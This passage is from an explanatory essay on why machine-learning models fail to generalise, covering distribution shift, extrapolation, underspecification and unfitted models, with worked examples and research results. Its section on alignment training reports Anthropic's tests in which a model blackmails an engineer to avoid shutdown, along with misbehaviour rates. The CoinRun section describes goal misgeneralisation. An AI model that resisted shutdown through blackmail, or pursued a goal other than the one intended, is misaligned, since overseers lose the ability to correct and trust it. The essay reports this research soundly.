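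Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Using only scores from before sepsis began, they found an AUC of 0.63. At a commonly used threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Changing the alert threshold would affect how many cases the model catches, but not its AUC.

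Distribution shift is an obvious possible explanation for the lower AUC at Michigan, since its patients and habits of care may differ from those at the three original health systems. Ordinary overfitting is less likely, given so many encounters and a fairly simple model. But Wong and colleagues also reported a result that suggests the way the AUC was measured contributed. When they included scores from up to three hours after the onset of sepsis, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range that Epic had claimed. Both calculations used the same patients and hospital, so a difference between hospitals cannot explain the rise.

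The likely explanation is that the model partly detected what doctors had already noticed. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined this in NEJM AI in 2024, using about 77,000 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected infection. By that last measure, the model was barely better than guessing when a warning would have been most useful. This resembles leakage, because a test that includes later scores gives the model information it would not have when doctors need the prediction.

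Shift did affect the model in other ways. A study of 24 hospitals found that in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients fell by about a third. The mix of patients had changed abruptly, and the workload the model created had changed too, whether or not its accuracy did.

Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. The news site STAT reported that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Both changes address the faulty measurement. STAT also reported that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients, which addresses differences between hospitals.

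## Inputs outside the range of the training data

A flu epidemic or a new block of large flats changes how common familiar cases are, but some new cases are unlike anything the source could have produced. They lie outside the support of P, where the training data put no limit on a model's error. Two models that agree everywhere in the support have the same training error and the same error on P, however much they differ elsewhere, so neither more source data nor reweighting would help choose between them. The prediction for an input outside the support depends on the form of the model and on how the training procedure sets its parameters.

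### The square beyond 1

In the running example, suppose a flexible model has learned y = x² exactly between 0 and 1 and continues above 1 along the tangent at x = 1. The slope there is 2, so the model predicts y = 2x − 1. Its error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², so its squared error is (x − 1)⁴, which averages 0.2 between 1 and 2.

The whole 0.2 comes from the distribution gap. The model has not overfitted, because it matches no chance features of a sample, and it has not underfitted, because it missed no pattern in the source. The error grows as inputs get further from the training range. At an input of 2 the model predicts 3 instead of 4, and at 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100.

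Other models that fit the source perfectly make different predictions above 1. With unlimited data, a nearest-neighbour rule also matches the square between 0 and 1, but it predicts the outcome at 1 for every higher input. Its error between 1 and 2 is 2.53, almost twice the 1.34 of the underfitted straight line. A quadratic has no error there. Accuracy on the source is therefore a poor guide to which of these models to trust above 1.

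### How neural networks continue

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so its predictions along any direction must eventually follow a straight line, though this could happen far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it tends to happen close to the data. They proved that along any direction from the origin, the slope of a two-layer network approaches a constant at a rate of one over the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for over 99% of the variance in the predictions outside the training range.

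The tangent is a simple case of this behaviour, but the theorem does not imply it. The theorem shows only that the slope depends on the direction and the training data. The best straight line for inputs between 1 and 2, among those that start from the correct value at 1, has a slope of 2.75 and an error of 0.0125. An analyst could not find that slope from the source cases, and at an input of 10 the line predicts about 26 instead of 100.

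As the theorem suggests, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear relations well, but only if the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input never varied in the training data, or when some inputs never changed sign. Xu and colleagues connect this to photo collections that lack some combinations of features, such as those in which camels appear only in deserts.

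Networks can extrapolate a curved relation if their designers build in the right kind of curve. Two-layer networks whose units square their input did well on the quadratic, but four-layer ones did not, because squaring repeatedly produces higher powers. Building in the right step also helps a network find the shortest route on a road map. The usual algorithm repeatedly adds the length of a road to a known distance, which is a linear step, and then keeps the smallest total, which is a non-linear step. Xu and colleagues found that a neural network with the non-linear step built into its design can handle maps larger than any in its training data. The designer has to know which step to include, or search for it.

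Methods that search for a formula can also return the wrong one. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) tests whether such methods can recover the equation of a surface. It gives them inputs from −5 to 5 along each axis, then tests them on inputs from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10. Methods that did well inside the original range often did much worse outside it, because their formulas matched the surface only locally. The largest distance between the predicted and true surfaces often grew proportionally more than the average distance, which suggests that the formulas failed in particular places rather than becoming less accurate everywhere.

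### Four kinds of "out of distribution"

Many authors call data out of distribution whenever the source and target distributions differ in any way, as Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) do in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. This definition covers flu patients during an epidemic, even if each resembles earlier patients. It also covers the running example after the rule changes to x² + 1, although no input is new.

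Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the definition of out-of-distribution data because it lets people believe they have made general progress when their results hold only in limited cases. They distinguish four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs, blurred versions of those photographs are a transformed distribution, and photographs of cats and dogs in another country are a related one. Foxes and houses belong to a complement distribution, which consists of what the training data leaves out. Computer-generated random static is a synthetic distribution. A method that works on blurred photographs may be useless for foxes, so a good result on one type is weak evidence about the others.

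A narrower definition counts a single input as out of distribution if the source would never or almost never produce it. This definition still covers two different problems. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), which also uses the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, counts both an unfamiliar breed of dog and a fox as out of distribution. One of the classifier's labels is correct for the dog, but neither is correct for the fox.

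### New inputs and new classes

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the unfamiliar breed as covariate shift and the fox as semantic shift. Researchers usually want a model to classify the unfamiliar dog correctly but to decline to answer for the fox. If 10% of the photographs show foxes, a classifier that always answers "cat" or "dog" will be wrong at least 10% of the time. Training on more photographs of cats and dogs would not lower that minimum, because the classifier needs another label or a way to decline to answer.

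A common way to decide when a model should refuse to predict is to train a classifier on the known classes and treat low confidence as a sign of novelty. The position paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that such a classifier was never trained to judge whether an input is familiar. In its example, a classifier that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane, and may be unsure about an ordinary dog that looks like a cat.

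A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs may not show what to do with them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that give each image a single novelty score. The scores separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but were much worse at separating different kinds of unfamiliar image, such as corrupted photographs and pictures of butterflies, a class missing from the training data. The difference matters because an engineer might clean up a corrupted photograph but would have to retrain the model to recognise butterflies.

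Some failures that seem to come from novel inputs have a different cause. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. It may fail on a Chinese sign, which its designers never meant it to handle, or on a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images. It may also fail on a sign that the training data covered, because the settings with the best overall score left that sign unlearned. Hodge and colleagues treat all of these as out of distribution in a broad sense, but only the Chinese sign is outside the range of the training data. More images would help with the rare sign, and the failure on the unlearned sign is underfitting.

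### The audit of RVL-CDIP

It can be hard to know which classes a data set contains. RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and resumes. Its 400,000 pages come from litigation against American tobacco companies and all date from before 2006. Larson and Leach (2026) found in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that other researchers had used documents that belong to these categories as out-of-distribution data. Gu and colleagues (2023) used receipts, which the benchmark files under "budget", and Sheikh and colleagues (2025) used business cards, which it files under "resume". Neither team could have known this, because the benchmark's creators never published definitions of the categories.

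A model that confidently labelled a receipt "budget" was right, but a test that treats receipts as an unknown class would count its confidence as a failure. A modern receipt may still look unlike any page in the tobacco archive, but it would then be a new input from a known class, and the model should classify it rather than refuse.

Larson and Leach tested the two problems separately. For the first, they collected 1,002 documents from other sources, most of them recent, that clearly belonged to one of the benchmark's categories. Seven models that use only the image of the page were 22 to 28 percentage points less accurate on these than on the original test pages. LayoutLM, which uses the text and its position on the page, lost only 2.4 points.

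Both unfamiliar inputs and errors in the benchmark's labels contributed to the drop. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. When Larson and Leach retrained the models on corrected labels, the image models' accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points on the new documents, but by at most 4 points on the original test set. With corrected labels in both training and testing, the image models were still 9 to 20 points less accurate on the new documents, but LayoutLM's drop almost disappeared.

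Larson and Leach collected 2,915 documents that belonged to no known category, such as court filings and sheet music, and checked whether models were less confident about them. Five of the image models separated these documents from the original test pages with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.93, but from new documents in known categories with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.67, not far above guessing. The text models' results hardly changed. They conclude that the image models "have overfit to the appearance of RVL-CDIP pages". This is overfitting in the contextual sense, because the whole archive shares that appearance.

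### Extrapolation tests that mostly test interpolation

Researchers can also overestimate how new their test cases are. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) reports over 700 tests on materials whose chemistry or structural symmetry was missing from the training data. Even fairly simple models did well on most of them. In the representation the study analysed, most tests consisted largely of materials in regions the training data covered well. The tests on which models did badly contained mainly materials outside those regions, and on those tests more training data or longer training helped little or made predictions worse.

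Whether a material is outside the range of the training data depends on how it is described to the model. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, explains that some models receive the density of electrons at each point in space instead of the names of the atoms. These models may therefore work for a wider range of compounds than the list of atoms in the training data suggests. But the review judges whether a prediction was interpolation by whether it turned out to be accurate. By that definition, a model can never fail at interpolation, so calling a prediction interpolation doesn't explain why it succeeded.

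*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) avoids this circularity by measuring distance before looking at accuracy. It trained language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each further in meaning from the training problems than the last. Training improved performance on the nearest set, but the gains shrank with distance and eventually became losses. The sets are small, so the exact point where the gains ended is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that support is better treated as a matter of degree.

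### Many inputs and the meaning of support

When a model has many inputs, almost every new case falls outside the training range on at least one of them. Suppose the inputs vary independently and there are 1,000 training cases. For any one input, a new case from the same source has a 0.2% chance of falling outside the training range. With 1,000 inputs, the chance of this happening on at least one is 86%. With 10,000, the number of pixels in a 100 by 100 greyscale image, it is practically certain. Real pixels are not independent, so the figures for images would differ, but every prediction about a new image might still seem to be extrapolation.

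That conclusion is wrong because a case can lie beyond every training case and still be one that the source can produce. The new cases all come from P, so they are inside its support by definition, and the guarantee for independent test cases holds however many inputs there are.

The literal definition of support, though, can be too broad to be useful. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 can produce any number, although it produces one above 10 only about once in 10²³ draws. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) therefore refers to an "effective training support" in its study of diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Models that had to combine several normal distributions were accurate when the result lay within this region, but errors remained a problem outside it.

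*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) warns that a region without samples can still have high probability density, so density is an unreliable way to define the region the training data covers. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where every number is 0, yet almost all inputs lie about 32 units from that point, because 1,000 small deviations add up. An input of all zeros would therefore be unlike anything in the training data, despite having the highest density.

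Under a more useful definition, an input is well inside the support if the source often produces cases that resemble it in the respects that affect the outcome. If the outcome is the square of one input and the other 9,999 are irrelevant, a case in which that one input is 1.5 is outside the old range in the way that matters. An unusual value among the others is harmless as long as the model ignores them. In practice, nobody has a complete list of these respects, so researchers measure resemblance using features that they have chosen or a model has learned. Those features can miss an important difference, just as features that separate cats from dogs may not distinguish an aeroplane from either.

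## When several patterns fit the training data equally well

A model can fail even on inputs made entirely of familiar parts. Suppose that every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A model can label these photographs perfectly by recognising either the animal or the ground. In a new set of photographs, half of the animals stand on the other kind of ground. A model that learned to recognise the animals is still 100% accurate, but one that learned to recognise the ground mislabels that half, so its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

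The second model makes no errors on the training data or on fresh photographs from the source, so its whole error of 50 points on the target is distribution gap. The cause is underspecification, which means that several models fit the source equally well but behave differently on the target. Here, the training data did not determine which of the two rules the model would learn. The model did not fit noise, because every label was correct, and it did not miss a regularity, because no rule could do better on the source.

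The training data include cows and sand but no cows on sand, so a photograph of a cow on sand lies outside their support. A few well-chosen cases would have prevented the failure. If 1% of 10,000 training photographs had shown an animal on the other kind of ground, the ground rule would have misclassified about 100 photographs and the animal rule none. A model that still relied on the ground would then be slightly underfitted.

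### Is it overfitting?

Many people would say that the second model has overfitted to a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere. There is a reasonable case for calling this overfitting, as there was for the model trained at a single hospital. The link between cows and grass is an accident of where the photographers were, and photographs from other places would expose the mistake and help correct it.

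But the usual check for overfitting can't detect this failure. A held-out sample from the same source also shows cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model that classifies by the ground scores 100% on it. A million more such photographs wouldn't change that. Simplifying the model could even make the problem worse, because the colour of the ground is probably easier to learn than the shape of an animal, so a penalty on complexity would favour the wrong cue.

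As with the hospital, "overfitting" is a fair name when somebody can identify the other places the photographs could have come from. Otherwise "underspecification" is more useful, because it points to the missing information. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues used another name, "shortcut learning", for cases where a model does well on ordinary test data by using a rule other than the intended one.

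### Equal test scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) begins with an example that involves no spurious feature. A standard model of an epidemic has two parameters, β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. It is 0.1 when β is 0.6 and D is 2, and also when β is 0.15 and D is 20. But the first epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30%. Epidemiologists need outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious, to choose between them.

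D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural networks many times, varying only random elements such as the starting parameters. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another huge image collection, and adapted 30 copies of it to ImageNet. Then they ran stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test set does not cover. Some used ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage, and one used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in brackets.

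| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Too bright | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images gave little indication of its score on damaged ones. Even on the ordinary test, two copies with almost the same accuracy labeled 16% of the images differently on average.

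These differences are good evidence of underspecification, but they don't explain most of the drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 points, while the copies differed from one another by only a few points. The shared drop may have come from images unlike anything in training, or all 50 copies may have learned the same wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that their method explores only some of the models that fit equally well, so the training data may support other patterns even when all the copies perform alike.

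D'Amour and colleagues found differences in other fields using the same approach. They built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in groups, so each model used a different selection of variants to represent the same groups. The models were about equally accurate for British people, but their accuracy varied much more for people of other backgrounds, and accuracy in one group was only weakly related to accuracy in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). They also trained copies of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences were. The copies' scores correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. But when they measured how strongly each copy associated professions with men or women, the correlation with actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The network's design and training text therefore did not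 make the shortcut unavoidable.

### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

Sometimes one cue fits the training data best but is the wrong one to use. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. They cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so a model had to use the ink to be as accurate as possible on images from the same source.

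Suppose half of all lesions are cancerous, a lesion's appearance gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the ink does so 95% of the time, with independent errors. The best rule on the source data is to follow the ink even when appearance disagrees, which is 95% accurate. In later use, nobody has drawn any ink, so the rule labels every lesion harmless and is right 50% of the time. A model that used only appearance would still be right 90% of the time. More source data would only confirm the choice of ink. This is concept drift because the relation between ink and cancer has changed, whereas in the photographs of cows and camels only the mix of inputs changed.

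Such reversals seem to be unusual. In most comparisons, models that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target, as they were on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. A large 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues found no trade-off between the two. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed some reversals because they compared too narrow a range of models.

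Teney and colleagues' main example is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images for detecting cancer in lymph nodes, with test images from a hospital that is absent from the training data. They started from ten trained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, longer training usually went with slightly higher accuracy on the hospitals in the training data and lower accuracy on the new hospital. They then built 24,000 more with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and showed more clearly that accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the hospitals in the training data, then fell.

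The downward trend disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other data sets, including Waterbirds, in which birds appear on backgrounds of land or water.

Teney and colleagues write that a model "overfits to ID data" (in-distribution data, meaning data from the source) after its accuracy on the target peaks. Stopping training early would help, as it does with ordinary overfitting. But ordinary overfitting eventually lowers accuracy on fresh source data, and here that accuracy was still rising. They attribute the reversals to "misspecification", meaning that minimising error on the source conflicts with doing well on the target. In statistics, the word usually means that the family of models doesn't contain the correct one, but here the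 family may well contain a rule that works on both.

The evidence shows that reversals happen with real data but, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge, not how often. The standard Camelyon17 classifiers varied little in source accuracy, and the clearest trend came from a method designed to produce unusual models. The trade-off is also not inevitable, since other researchers have beaten the best of these classifiers on both source and target by building in knowledge of the task. Still, anyone who keeps only the models with the highest source accuracy may unknowingly discard the best one for the target.

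### The wrong goal in CoinRun

Underspecification can also affect what a system appears to aim for. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agents still made their way skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

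Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for when an agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An agent that had lost its abilities would die or get stuck and also earn little reward, so the score alone does not distinguish the two failures. To tell them apart, the researchers compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be under a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that reliably went to the wrong square, and 7% to one that got stuck when it started from a new position. The difference matters for safety because an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to do harm, while an incompetent one causes only accidents.

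"Go to the end" could mean reaching the wall at the end of the level or continuing to move right. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it got that far. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different versions of the goal.

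In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training ruled out that choice, so whether it was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

The CoinRun result was consistent across random seeds, so comparing retrained copies would not have revealed the ambiguity. More levels of the same kind would not have revealed it either, since the coin would still be at the end. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random location in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the agent then learned to collect coins wherever they were. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), kept the coin at the end in training but let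 an agent continue learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without giving it reward information for those levels. It reports that this agent also learned the right goal.

### Alignment training in language models

Alignment training is meant to make language models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic tests its Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which a model working on its own could reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this unethical behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

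Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

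A smaller data set that was less similar to the test worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on its 3 million tokens improved results on the test dilemmas as much as training on the larger set's roughly 85 million, and the model also did better in the audits.

Ordinary overfitting does not explain why the first approach failed in the audits. The model's misbehaviour rate was 1% on test dilemmas that resembled the training examples but were not copies of them, so it had learned something that carried over to new cases of the same kind, though not to other kinds. One could call this overfitting to the test in the contextual sense, because the test score, as with contaminated benchmarks, was no longer a good guide to behaviour elsewhere.

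Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misbehaviour to gaps in the training data. Claude 4's alignment training consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from its earlier training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. As evidence, they found that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use there. Both results suggest that the misbehaviour arose because the inputs were outside the range of the alignment training.

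Other results point to underspecification. The model behaved well in all the training dilemmas, with or without ethical reasoning. Good behaviour alone fits either a narrow rule against certain tricks or a broad principle. Adding the reasoning lowered the rate from 15% to 3%, perhaps because it made the broad principle a better fit. But the responses with reasoning may also have been better in other ways, and both figures come from the test dilemmas, not the audits.

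Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They trained models on different documents about how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. This resembles the experiments with retrained copies, except that the variation came from deliberately chosen documents. The alignment examples were consistent with more than one set of values, and the earlier documents determined which set a model learned.

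However, better behaviour on one test can carry over to others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out fixes that suited only one.

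In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post on an Anthropic research team's work, Lindsey (2026) nonetheless writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both explanations fit this observation. The model may have learned a narrow rule that suited all its training examples, or the training may have included nothing relevant to the other contexts. One way to find out which is to vary the earlier training, as Li and colleagues did. Another is to look inside the model, since two models can give the same answers on every test for different reasons. Lindsey's team is now doing more of this to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because it expects a model's written reasoning to reveal less as models improve.

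### Warning signs inside a network

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements that could predict failures using only source data. Just before its final step, an image classifier represents each image as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for images of one class form a cloud. They measured each cloud's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions of spread that matter for telling classes apart. They also measured its "utility", a score from 0 to 1 that is higher, other things being equal, when the classes are easier to separate.

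Researchers trained networks of five types, with many different settings, on small photographs in ten classes. They then refitted only the final step and tested how well the networks' representations worked for classes that had not appeared in training. Networks with almost the same accuracy on the original classes gave very different results on the new ones. Low dimension and low utility were associated with poor results on the new classes, and these two measures predicted those results much better than accuracy on the original classes did.

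In the formula that Chou and colleagues use, the difficulty of separating the classes is proportional to dimension divided by utility, for a given spread. If dimension and utility both fall by half, the original classes are as easy to separate as before. This may help explain why source accuracy doesn't indicate a problem.

Chou and colleagues also examined 20 publicly available types of ImageNet classifier, each released in two versions. The newer version was always more accurate on ImageNet. But when the older version had higher dimension and utility, it did better on other data sets.

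Chou and colleagues conclude that the weaker networks had learned overly specialised features, and they compare this to shortcut learning. The comparison is plausible but indirect, because they tested the networks on new classes after refitting the final step, whereas a camel on grass belongs to a class from training and the model has to label it without refitting. A low dimension might suggest that a network has discarded useful information, but it would not show whether the network had kept information about the animal or the ground.

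## Models that were never fitted to data

The models in the earlier sections all learned something from their training data, even if it was the wrong thing. Other models learn nothing about their task from data, because nobody supplied any or because training failed. A model is unfitted with respect to a dataset if its parameters would have been the same even if the outcomes in the data had been different. Such a model may be badly wrong, but it cannot have overfitted those data.

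### How a model ends up unfitted

People set many rules by hand. Retail managers often assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months won't come back. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) cite a study in which this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a much more complex statistical model. Sometimes there are no outcomes to fit a model to. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes notes that a university that wants students who will flourish over a whole career would have to wait at least 20 years to measure their success.

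Other unfitted models come from theory and use assumed parameters. An epidemiologist can run the standard epidemic model before anyone has counted a case, by guessing how fast the disease spreads and how long patients stay infectious. A bad guess can make the forecast far off even if the equations are sound.

A model may also come from another task. Psychologists have fitted linear models to an expert's judgements, without using the outcomes the expert was trying to predict, and then used the models unchanged to predict those outcomes. In one study Dawes describes, 29 clinical psychologists used a personality test to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of the 29, a model of the psychologist's judgements was more accurate than the psychologist.

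Finally, a bug in the learning system can discard every update, so the parameters keep their starting values. In the running example, a model whose parameters all stay at zero predicts 0 for every input, and its mean squared error between 0 and 1 is 0.2. The model never used the data, so this is not underfitting. The line that got stuck with a slope of zero had at least learned the average outcome of 1/3, which gives an error of 0.089, so it was underfitted.

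### Wrong assumptions instead of estimation error

An unfitted model doesn't depend on a training sample, so it has no estimation error and no variance across training samples. Apart from noise, all of its error comes from the assumptions built into it, or from arbitrary starting values if training failed. More data can reveal that error but won't reduce it. Because the model was fixed before anyone saw the data, every available case can be used to test it, and no separate test set is needed.

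Suppose someone who has never seen the data in the running example predicts that the outcome equals the input. The mean squared error of this rule is 0.033 between 0 and 1, and 1.033 between 1 and 2. The best straight line for the old range, y = x − 1/6, has errors of 0.0056 and 1.339. The unfitted rule's error is therefore six times as large as the line's on the old range, but smaller on the new one.

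The fitted line has the same slope as "predict x" but is 1/6 lower. Between 0 and 1, "predict x" is too high by 1/6 on average, and fitting corrects this. Between 1 and 2, "predict x" is too low by 5/6 on average, so lowering it by 1/6 makes it worse. The rule's advantage there is luck, since "predict x/2" has the same error as "predict x" between 0 and 1 (1/30), but its error between 1 and 2 is 3.03, more than twice that of the fitted line.

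With noisy data, an unfitted rule can also predict better than a fitted line on the old range. The error of "predict x" is 0.028 higher than the best line's, however many cases there are. If the noise has a variance of 1, a line fitted to n cases has an estimation error of about 2/n, so it takes about 75 cases for the fitted line to do better than the rule on average.

### Is it a failure to generalise?

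A model that was never fitted to data can't fail to generalise in the narrow sense, even if its predictions are useless. Its error on a sample from the source distribution P equals, on average, its error on P, so its expected generalisation gap is zero.

People also use "failure to generalise" for a rule that works in one setting but not in another, which can happen whether or not the rule was fitted to data. "Predict x" has a distribution gap of exactly 1, so if somebody had used it successfully between 0 and 1, it would be fair to say that its success did not generalise. But if a rule has never worked anywhere, it is clearer to say that its assumptions were wrong, because "failure to generalise" implies an earlier success and may lead people to look for a difference between the old and new data.

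Whether a model taken from another task generalises depends on which task is meant. A model fitted to an expert's judgements may predict that expert's next hundred judgements very well and still predict the outcomes badly. It generalises to new judgements, but it has no fit to outcomes from which it could generalise.

### Equal weights against regression

Dawes's main example concerns 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon. Researchers used each student's standardised test score, college grades and the selectivity of their college to predict how professors would later rate them. When they fitted regression weights to half of the students and tested the weights on the other half, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the professors' ratings. Putting the inputs on a common scale and weighting them equally gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings had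 a correlation of 0.19, although only 23 of the students had comparable ones.

The table shows Dawes's figures for these students and for two other data sets. One was used to tell psychosis from neurosis using 11 personality scores, and the other to predict first-year grades at the University of Illinois from ten inputs. For the random models, Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, chose the sign of each weight in advance and drew its size at random.

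| Correlation with the outcome | 861 patients | 90 Illinois students | 111 Oregon students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Models of the judges | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Random weights | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Regression, new cases | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Regression, its own data | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Equal weights beat regression for both groups of students but did clearly worse for the patients. The patient data had 78 cases per input, and regression predicted new patients as well as the ones it was fitted to. Dawes estimates that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per input to beat equal weights.

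The exact size of the weights often matters little. If x and y are uncorrelated and equally variable, 2x + y and x + 2y still have a correlation of 0.8. When the task is to choose between two options, the size may not matter at all. If one option is at least as good on every input, every model whose weights have the right signs will favour it. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* found that this pattern was common in 51 real data sets, as were two others that help simple rules.

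A rough guess at the coefficients can beat fitting them when data are scarce, as in the ten-input example from the section on overfitting. Fitting all ten coefficients to 20 cases gave an expected error of 1.5, of which 0.5 came from fitting noise. If each input has a variance of 1, the true coefficients are all about 0.45 in size. An analyst who knows their signs and guesses one size for all ten will have a lower expected error than the fitted model with any guess from 0.23 to 0.67. With 200 cases, the guess would have to be between 0.38 and 0.51. A single wrong sign adds 0.8 to the error, even if the size is right.

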